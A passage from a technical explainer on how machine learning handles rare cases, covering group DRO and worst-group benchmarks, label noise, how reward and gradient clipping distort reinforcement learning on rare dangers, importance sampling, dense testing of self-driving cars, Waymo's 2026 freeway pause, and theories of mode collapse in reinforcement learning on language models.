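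Avoiding group labels is much harder, because most of these methods still need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, designed tests closer to a small medical project, with 800 training images and 200 for validation. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images, which they found were too few for choosing settings reliably. They improved results most consistently by generating altered images to fill the missing combinations, with a person or a second model checking the labels.

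### The benchmarks in 2026

Waterbirds and CelebA are still the standard tests. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen methods, including its own, POTER. The table shows worst-group accuracy for six of them.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | none | 62.6% | 47.7% |
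| JTT | validation | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| AFR | validation | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| DFR | training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| POTER | validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in 2019. Since then, researchers have mostly made progress on this benchmark by reaching the same accuracy with fewer group labels.

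Results also depend heavily on the choice of network and training setup. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tested four pretrained networks on the two datasets. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with training on average loss, while averages for the methods designed to protect the worst group ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs in which worst-group accuracy was unusually low, so they somewhat overstate how well the methods perform.

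Researchers also use group DRO for language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several uses, including DoReMi, which runs group DRO on a small model to set how much of each kind of text goes into a larger model's training data.

### When a rare pattern is noise

Giving rare cases extra weight does harm if they are mistakes. The risk is greatest for forms of DRO that don't use groups and instead minimise the loss on the share of examples where it is highest, as CVaR does. Suppose 1,000 ramp photographs include 10 icy ramps, and the staff have accidentally labelled 30 dry ramps as icy. A network that has so far learned only to answer "dry" has the same high loss on all 40. Training on the worst 4% would then concentrate on a set in which three quarters of the labels are wrong. A variant called DORO discards the examples with the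 highest losses, but at this stage this would not separate the icy ramps from the mislabelled dry ones.

Wrong labels can sharply lower worst-group accuracy even when the groups are known. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. In a small group, mislabelled examples can far outnumber correctly labelled ones. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, and flipping 30% of their labels marks about 1,049 of them as waterbirds, while only about 39 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their label.

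POTER handles wrong labels better because it weights training examples by their features instead of their loss. It starts from a small reference set with correct class and group labels, drawn mainly from the minority groups, and gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of reference examples in the same class. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" does not look much like a real waterbird on land, so its weight falls. With 30% of the labels wrong, POTER still scored 85.3% on Waterbirds.

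Correcting wrong labels can also suppress a rare group. Jo and colleagues tested a method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, using data with label errors only in the minority groups. As the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At the 60% error rate, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3%.

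High loss and rarity therefore cannot show whether a pattern is real. New labels from people who have not seen the old ones can show this, at least for a sample of the doubtful examples. Another test is whether training on an example improves predictions on new data. When Feldman and Zhang removed influential memorised photographs, accuracy fell on related test images, which would not happen if the photographs had been errors. But this test cannot distinguish a mistake from a genuine case so rare that nothing like it appears in the test set. For a case like that, someone has to check the real conditions the example came from.

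### When equalising makes everyone worse

Levelling down means reducing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. If two groups have accuracies of 95% and 85%, a model that scores 85% on both closes the gap without improving accuracy for either group. An objective that penalises the gap would reward this change, but group DRO would not, because the worst group's loss stays the same.

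Group DRO can still do a lot of harm for a small benefit. Training on average loss sets the single-speed robot's speed to 9.992 km/h, which gives an average loss of 0.064. Group DRO sets it to 6 km/h, which reduces the loss on ice from 63.9 to 16 but raises the loss on ordinary ramps from almost nothing to 16, so the average loss also rises to 16.

Comparing every group's accuracy before and after shows which kind of change has taken place. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, sampling the groups equally lowered both average accuracy, from 82.8% to 81.2%, and worst-group accuracy, from 66.4% to 64.8%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a better result from a single run on Waterbirds, where retraining with automatically inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points.

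Even a large gain for the worst group can mean more mistakes in total. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. In 1,000 photographs with the same mix as the training data, that means 35 more errors, though only about 12 of the photographs would show the rare group, waterbirds on land. The tradeoff probably isn't worthwhile for sorting holiday photographs of birds, but it makes sense if mistakes on the rare group are much more serious, or if that group will be more common in use than in training.

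A group that no model can predict well causes a different problem. Suppose some ramp photographs are too dark to judge and half of them show ice. The best possible cross-entropy loss on that group is 0.69. Reducing the loss on clear photographs below 0.69 then doesn't improve the group DRO objective, because the dark photographs determine the maximum. The developer could estimate how low the loss on the dark photographs can go by training a separate model on them. If that model's loss also stays at 0.69, it is better to leave those photographs out of the worst-group objective and fit the robot with a lamp.

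## Reinforcement learning when dangerous conditions seldom occur

Loss weights and group DRO work on a fixed dataset, where the rare examples are present from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model gathers its own data as it trains, and the environment determines how often a dangerous condition occurs. If a robot encounters ice on 1 run in 1,000, most updates to its policy use no icy runs.

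### Batches without ice

Suppose the delivery robot has a faster setting that gains 0.05 points a run but makes the robot fall on icy ramps, which it meets in one run in 1,000. Each fall subtracts 100 points. On average, the setting changes the score by 0.05 − 0.001 × 100 = −0.05 points a run, so the robot should not use it.

Each update uses 64 runs. If the robot tries the faster setting on all of them, the chance that none is icy is $0.999^{64} = 0.938$, so in about 94% of batches the setting appears to gain 0.05 points a run. Most of the other batches include one fall, which makes the setting appear to lose about 1.5 points a run.

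These errors cancel out in the long run, because the few large losses outweigh the many small gains. But the outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so it takes about 16,000 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.025, half the loss that training has to detect. The first 20 updates also have a 28% chance of containing no ice, and by then the policy may strongly favour the faster setting. Later falls will reverse this preference only if training continues long enough.

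Some training methods handle rare events better than others. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compared PPO, a widely used gradient method, with an evolutionary method that tries out whole policies and builds on the best. The two methods performed about equally well when significant events were always present, but as the events became rarer, PPO got much worse and the evolutionary method did not. These events were opportunities to earn a reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about rare dangers.

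### How stabilising methods turn noise into error

A single fall can change a policy drastically, so developers often limit the size of rewards or updates. To see the effect, let the policy have one parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of choosing the faster setting. The usual estimate of the gradient from $n$ runs is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_i)}{\partial \theta},$$

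where $a_i$ is the setting on run $i$ and $A_i$ is that run's advantage. A positive $\hat g$ makes the faster setting more probable. If the policy currently picks each setting half the time, the derivative is +½ for a fast run and −½ for a slow one.

In this example, a slow run earns 0, a fast run earns 0.05, and a fall, which can happen only in a fast run, earns −100. For a batch of 32 fast and 32 slow runs, the gradient estimate $\hat g$ is 0.0125 if there is no fall and −0.769 if there is one. About 31 batches in 1,000 contain a fall.

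Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. With a lower limit of −1, a fall counts as −1 and the faster setting appears to gain 0.049 points a run. Any lower limit closer to zero than about −50 makes the faster setting appear to gain points.

Advantage normalisation divides every advantage in a batch by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch without a fall, the standard deviation is 0.025, so the update becomes 40 times as large. In a batch with one fall, it is 12.4, so the update shrinks to about a twelfth. A single run in a batch of 64 cannot have a normalised advantage greater in magnitude than $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, so a penalty of a million points for a fall has almost the same effect as a penalty of 100.

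Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. A limit of 0.1 doesn't change the gradients from batches without falls, but after a fall it cuts the update from 0.769 to 0.1.

| Method | $\hat g$ without a fall | $\hat g$ with one fall | Sum over 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0125 | −0.769 | −12 |
| Reward clipping at −1 | +0.0125 | +0.004 | +12 |
| Advantage normalisation | +0.5 | −0.062 | +483 |
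| Gradient clipping at 0.1 | +0.0125 | −0.1 | +9 |

These calculations assume the policy is evenly split, to show which way each method pushes it. Only the unmodified update favours the slow setting. Normalisation looks especially bad because the example has almost no other variation in reward. If ordinary rewards also varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, normalisation would still favour the faster setting, but by much less. If the standard deviation were more than about 7 points, normalisation would favour the slow one.

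Reward clipping changes the optimum, so no amount of data corrects the error. Advantage normalisation would not change the optimum if every batch had the same divisor, since that would only change the step size. Recalculating the divisor on small batches causes the error because it shrinks exactly the updates that contain a fall. Clipping a whole batch's gradient also leaves the optimum unchanged if each batch is large enough to contain its proper share of falls, but a batch of 64 runs is too small.

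Some methods clip the gradient of each example before averaging, which can move the optimum even with unlimited data. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the points are 0 and 40% are 1. The true mean is 0.4. Each point pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to the distance between them. If clipping limits that force to 0.3, the estimate settles at 0.2, where the pulls balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3).

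*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to test a method that adjusts the limit during training. As the estimate neared the majority, most of the gradients became small, and the method kept lowering the limit to match. Eventually every point had the same tiny effect on the estimate, so the larger group outweighed the smaller one and the estimate went to 0. Setting a minimum for the limit prevented this.

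### What clipping costs a rare class

The clearest measurements of this harm come from experiments on differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one example can affect a trained model. The standard method for training with this guarantee clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. The experiments used supervised learning, so they provide evidence for the mechanism but don't show how often it harms reinforcement learning.

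In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. The other digits had about 6,000 examples each. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the eights had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Limiting gradients to a length of 1 therefore removes a larger proportion of the gradient for the eights.

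| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Accuracy on "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the eights to 93%, and so did noise alone, so most of the loss came from combining them. A batch of 256 contained only two or three eights, and once clipping had shortened their gradients, the noise was large enough to obscure them. Training for longer did not close the gap.

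Clipping can change both the length and the direction of the average gradient. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects in networks trained without noise on a similar set of digits. Accuracy on the rare eights was 93.5% when only the length was wrong and 84.1% when only the direction was wrong. In the second case, accuracy on the common twos was still 96.8%. A developer can compensate for short gradients with a higher learning rate, but a wrong direction leads training towards a different solution.

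A group's size only partly determines how much accuracy it loses, so the smallest group does not always lose the most. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private model did well on reptiles, although they were fairly rare in its set of nature photographs. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found no consistent extra loss for the minority in two datasets about people. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) derives an upper limit on a group's error that rises as the group gets smaller and as its features get weaker relative to the noise.

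Tighter clipping can help when privacy is required, because a tighter limit reduces the noise needed to guarantee privacy. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that this could delay the appearance of an accuracy gap. Reinforcement learning without a privacy guarantee does not get this benefit.

### Drawing rare events more often

In a simulator, developers can make ice as common as they like. Importance sampling draws rare events more often than they occur and weights them down to keep the estimate correct. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome $x$ and $q$ its probability in the simulator, then

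$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x)\right].$$

Suppose half of the simulated ramps are icy. Each icy run then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary run gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. After weighting, a fall contributes −0.2 and an ordinary fast run about +0.1, so the average is −0.05, which is the correct value. The standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 0.15, so the same precision takes about 1/445 as many runs. Fewer than 1% of 64-run batches would now make the faster setting look better.

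*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) proposed sampling each kind of event in proportion to the size of its contribution to the total value. On the ramp, falls contribute 0.1 in absolute value and ordinary gains contribute 0.05, so two thirds of the simulated ramps should be icy. The paper's algorithm learns this proportion as it runs.

They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while a standard method, temporal-difference learning, took much longer to reach the same figure. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimate for each situation from its estimates for the situations that follow. However, *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference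 learning for rare event prediction* proves that one version of this method needs far less data than averaging the outcomes of complete runs.

Frank and colleagues only evaluated a fixed policy, whereas *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) improves the policy and the sampling together. After each simulated run, it updates the policy with weighted rewards, then changes the simulator's settings to make the next gradient estimate less noisy. A developer doesn't have to identify the dangerous condition beforehand.

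The main test of OFFER used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. Ordinary policy-gradient training improved on the normal episodes but made almost no progress overall, since the rare ones accounted for most of the penalty. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and did far better overall, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly.

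In a second version, the policy could not detect which kind of episode it was in, like the robot without an ice sensor. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 90%. It again did much better overall, and it soon caught up on the normal episodes, because the two kinds were similar enough that what the policy learned in one applied to the other. Ciosek and Whiteson also scaled the step size separately for each parameter, which let them handle very large penalties without clipping the rewards.

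Importance sampling requires a simulator that represents the danger realistically, and calculating the weights requires the true probability of the event. An error in that probability can change which setting training selects. The faster setting breaks even when 1 run in 2,000 is icy. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000 but the developer enters 1 in 1,000, training will reject the faster setting even though it gains an average of 0.017 points a run.

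### Changing the objective or the scenarios

Importance sampling estimates the same average with less noise. A CVaR objective counts only the worst share of runs, so even with perfect information, the best policy under it can differ from the policy with the best average. In the first ramp example, crawling scored better than full speed under CVaR.

Training on CVaR takes many runs because only the worst ones supply the gradient. If the gradient comes from the worst 1%, a developer needs 6,400 runs to get 64 useful ones. In a batch of 64, the worst 1% is a single run, and 94% of such batches have no ice, so even their worst run is an ordinary one. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by supplying more bad ones, provided that the weights are also used to determine which runs belong to the worst 1%.

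Developers can also train on deliberately hard scenarios, often by adding a second model that learns to cause failures. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that earlier versions of this method for self-driving cars do not reflect how seldom dangerous moments occur. Their version limits how much the second model can interfere, so it has to pick the moments when interfering is most likely to cause a crash. The driving model learns to balance safety against efficiency.

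Without weights, training on hard scenarios can make a policy too cautious. If half of the training ramps are icy and a fall loses 1 point, the faster setting appears to lose an average of 0.475 points a run, though it would gain 0.049 in real use. A developer may choose to accept this, especially if the true rate of ice is unknown, but the training then optimises something other than average performance in use.

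### The curse of rarity in driving

Self-driving cars have the same problem on a much larger scale. Liu and Feng call it the "curse of rarity". Dangerous situations are so rare and varied that most driving data contain hardly any information about them. In perception tasks, common cases can outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as the cars become safer, because they produce fewer crashes to learn from.

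Their theorem compares two estimates of the gradient. One uses all the data, and the other replaces the contribution of every non-critical example with zero. If non-critical examples contribute nothing on average, both estimates have the correct mean. If the typical squared size of a gradient is also the same for critical and non-critical examples, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{all}}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{critical}}),$$

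where $\rho$ is the share of critical data. With one critical example in a million, using everything makes the variance at least a million times as large.

The ramp example does not meet the condition on non-critical data, because the ordinary runs supply the gain of 0.05. Replacing them with zero would give an estimated loss of 0.1 points a run instead of 0.05, which would still reject the faster setting. But if the penalty for a fall were 10 points, the estimate would be −0.01 when the true value was +0.04, and the faster setting would be wrongly rejected. Liu and Feng accept that the condition need only hold approximately, and say that choosing which events to call critical is difficult. In the longer version of their article, they explain that crashes alone are not enough. Training also needs near misses, to compare manoeuvres that ended in a crash with ones that avoided it.

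Besides making better use of rare data, they suggest two approaches. One is to build models that generalise better, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. The other is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for example with roadside sensors.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the vehicles around the self-driving car, not the car itself, to create dangerous situations. For that task, uneventful driving really does carry almost no information.

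Their method first calculates, for each moment, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. It then removes the moments with no such risk and joins up the rest, so that training treats each critical moment as if it directly followed the last. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. By skipping the 28 time steps in between, the method linked the collision directly to the decisions that led to it.

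In a first experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and earned 20 points for causing a crash and nothing otherwise. The dense method discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network steadily learned to cause more crashes with dense training but made no progress with ordinary training. Both versions used the same learning algorithm and reward and differed only in their training data, so the comparison isolates the effect well.

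Feng and colleagues combined the method with importance sampling, because causing crashes does not show how safe a car is in normal traffic. The surrounding vehicles drove normally most of the time and made a hostile manoeuvre only at selected moments, with a known probability. In simulated two-lane highway traffic, the crash rate per test was 0.32%, compared with 0.000016% in normal traffic. Each crash therefore counted, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash in the final estimate.

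| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests with the dense method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

The figures are the numbers of tests needed to reach the same precision. The method was about 2,100 times as fast in simulation and more than 100,000 times as fast on the tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The track figures for normal traffic were calculated, because nobody could run 25 million track tests.

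The estimates can still be wrong if the sampling is flawed. When the researchers collected data with the same policy they were training, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate, so they collected all the data with a separate, fixed policy instead. The study mainly varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout. It did not cover weather, so a car could do well in these tests without ever driving on ice. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses the test environment generates could speed up the training of self-driving cars, but leave this to future work.

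### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a good average safety record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped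 freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its service on city streets continued.

Both parts of this record can be true, because a rare condition has little effect on an overall crash rate. Suppose, for illustration, that freeway closures made up 0.1% of a fleet's miles and that its cars had ten times the human rate of injury crashes there. If their rate everywhere else was 82% below the human one, the overall reduction would still be about 81%. Waymo says the real incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected the figure.

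No public evidence links these incidents to a reward function. The cause could equally be how the cars detect a closure, out-of-date maps or hand-written driving rules.

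## Why reinforcement learning drops uncommon correct answers

Reinforcement learning can make a correct answer rarer when the policy already seldom produces it, even though the answer earns the full reward.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by a ramp, a side street or a lift. It earns 1 for arriving on time by any route and 0 for failing to arrive. Training can still leave it using only the ramp, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the cause is the training dynamics, which reinforce common answers more. Others think it is the objective, whose optimal policy may itself be concentrated on a few answers. If the dynamics are the cause, a different optimiser could help without any change to the objective.

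### Why the objective allows a collapse

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the total probability of a correct answer:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y),$$

where $C$ is the set of correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy with all its probability on correct answers reaches the maximum of 1. A robot that always takes the ramp scores 1, and so does one that splits its runs evenly between the three routes, or 90/9/1. They describe the objective as indifferent to how the policy divides its probability among correct answers.

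The objective gives the same reward whether a policy splits its probability evenly or unevenly among correct answers, so it would not make the policy collapse by itself. But if something else makes the split uneven, the objective does not correct it.

### How common answers become more common

Lochab and colleagues attribute the imbalance to sampling. They analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR method that calculates advantages within a group of sampled answers. In their simplified model, every answer has its own logit $z$ and a probability proportional to $e^z$, so the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is $z_1 - z_2$.

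If a rollout produces answer $y_j$ with advantage $A_j$, gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit of answer $i$ by

$$\eta A_j\,(\mathbf{1}[y_j = i] - \pi_i).$$

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the $\pi_i$ terms cancel across the group. All correct answers have the same advantage, $A^+$. If correct answer $i$ appears $N_i$ times, its logit therefore rises by $\eta A^+ N_i$. Among $K$ rollouts it appears $K\pi_i$ times on average, so with $A^+$ held fixed, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is

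$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta A^+ K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2).$$

This is positive whenever answer 1 is the more common of the two.

Suppose the robot takes the ramp on 60% of runs and the side street on 30%, and fails on the other 10%. A group of eight runs might contain five by the ramp, two by the side street and one failure. The mean reward is 0.875, so each success has an advantage of 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ramp's logit rises by 0.0625 and the side street's by 0.025, which raises the ratio of their probabilities from 2 to 2.08. Both routes worked every time, but the ramp got more reinforcement because the robot tried it more often. The next group will probably contain slightly more ramp runs.

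Reinforcement learning can come to favour one correct answer even when all the correct answers start equally likely. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 updates. When the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, one came to dominate in each of five runs. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each. The objective was identical in every run, so chance differences between samples must have determined which output dominated. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the initially most probable one always came to dominate.

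### The sampling threshold

A rare answer gets no direct reinforcement from a group that does not contain it. The chance that an answer with probability $\pi$ appears at least once in $K$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-\pi)^K.$$

| Probability of the answer | Appears in a group of 8 | Appears in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

Lochab and colleagues argue that a correct answer gets practically no gradient and cannot recover if its probability is far below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, $1/K$ is 12.5%. The other correct answers keep gaining probability, so the rare answer's share of the successes shrinks further.

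Rare correct answers can sometimes recover. An answer's chance of appearing in the group falls smoothly as it becomes rarer, with no threshold at which it drops to zero, and a rare answer that does appear gets the same advantage as any other correct answer. Even an answer that does not appear can gain probability. If the robot fails in the same way on 90% of runs, making that failure less likely frees probability for everything else, including correct routes missing from the group. The simplified model also gives every answer a separate logit, whereas a language model's answers share parameters, so reinforcing one proof can make a similar proof more likely even if the model did not sample it.

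### Does expected reward always cause collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, on a policy with a separate logit for each outcome. It gives

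$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ its advantage. Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, so the right-hand side becomes $a\,(p_i - p_j)$. If that shared advantage is positive, the more common outcome pulls ahead. The loop therefore does not depend on sampling noise, except to break an exact tie.

It does depend on the optimiser. The factors $p_i$ and $p_j$ come from taking the ordinary gradient with respect to the logits. Natural policy gradient, an established alternative, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. For this policy, that cancels both factors:

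$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = a_i - a_j = r_i - r_j.$$

Under the natural gradient, equally rewarded outcomes keep their ratio, although the objective is still expected reward. With limited samples the ratio fluctuates, and a rare outcome can vanish by chance, but the log-ratio has no expected drift towards the common one. The claim that collapse is independent of the algorithm is therefore broader than the theorem supports. The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which is the natural-gradient equation, and under that equation outcomes with equal rewards do not diverge.

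The theorem also does not cover policies trained with an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability widely) or a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds as long as the objective remains expected return, and either term changes the objective.

The theorem still matters in practice because developers usually train language models with variants of the ordinary gradient. But the push weakens as the policy improves, since the advantage of a correct answer is one minus the policy's accuracy. The table shows the robot's progress from the same starting point, with one kind of failure and no sampling noise.

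| Accuracy | Ramp / side street, ordinary gradient | Ratio | Ramp / side street, natural gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% / 30% | 2 | 60% / 30% | 2 |
| 99% | 79% / 20% | 4 | 66% / 33% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 91% / 9% | 10 | 66.6% / 33.3% | 2 |

Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio grows without limit, but only as the failure rate approaches zero. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes about nine times as much training as going from 90% to 99%. Lochab and colleagues say the divergence accelerates as the gap widens, but this holds only if the advantage stays the same. GRPO normalises its advantages, which makes late updates larger. On average, this changes how quickly training reaches each row of the table, but not the figures in the row. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no failures, so they produce no update.

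Sinha and colleagues also tested their argument on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training, but almost all of its runs ended at the one with more paths. If every path were equally likely, 83% of runs would have ended there, so the number of paths alone does not explain the result. Dividing each reward by how often its destination occurred kept both destinations in use. GRPO can therefore stop reaching a solution it has already found. The experiment did not compare optimisers on the same objective, so it cannot show that the objective alone caused this.

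### The optimum under a KL penalty

The rival account starts from the policy that training would reach if it optimised perfectly. At the optimum under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

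where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this ratio that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If the reward is 1.0 for the ramp and 0.9 for the side street, and $\beta$ is 0.01, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even if the reference policy is nine times as likely to choose the side street as the ramp, the optimal policy is about 2,400 times as likely to choose the ramp.

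They also conclude that when two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. If the reference policy takes the ramp twice as often as the side street, so does the optimal policy, for any value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore does not make an uncommon answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

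GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself causes diversity to collapse, regardless of the algorithm. This is convincing when rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak, because a perfect optimiser would then abandon all but the best-scoring answers. It is less convincing when rewards are equal, because the optimum then keeps the reference policy's split between correct answers. That explains why training does not revive an answer the reference policy already neglects, but not why a policy that starts with a 60/40 split between two correct answers would end with 99/1.

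*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, but that probability can be too small to matter. At odds of 22,000 to one, a user would need about 15,000 samples for an even chance of getting the less likely answer.

The same paper shows that an entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum gives them equal probability. Under the formula, wrong answers always keep some probability, although Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus leaves them none. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and three correct answers among 20, wrong answers keep about 0.03% in total. These results describe the optimum, which training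 may not reach.

Another explanation is the direction in which the penalty measures divergence from the reference policy. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new policy's answers, so it can penalise dropping an answer only slightly. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers and penalises omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also consider this choice a neglected factor. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that in reinforcement learning, changing the penalty also changes the optimum, and that the optimum under forward KL can be concentrated too.

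The exponential formula also assumes that the training data come from the reference policy, but training often reuses answers from an earlier version of the model. Liu (2026), in *data drifting in ppo*, shows that the solution is biased when the policy that generated the data differs from the reference policy. Two answers with the same advantage can then get different multipliers, so their ratio may change even at the optimum.

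### When training misses the optimum

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. As the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. Training with a very weak penalty therefore has a single, fairly diverse optimum, whereas any split between the correct answers is optimal when there is no penalty.

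The value of $\beta$ also determines the optimum's accuracy. For an accuracy of 90%, $\beta$ must be 0.45 if the base model is right half the time, and 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time. At much smaller values, the optimum is almost perfectly accurate.

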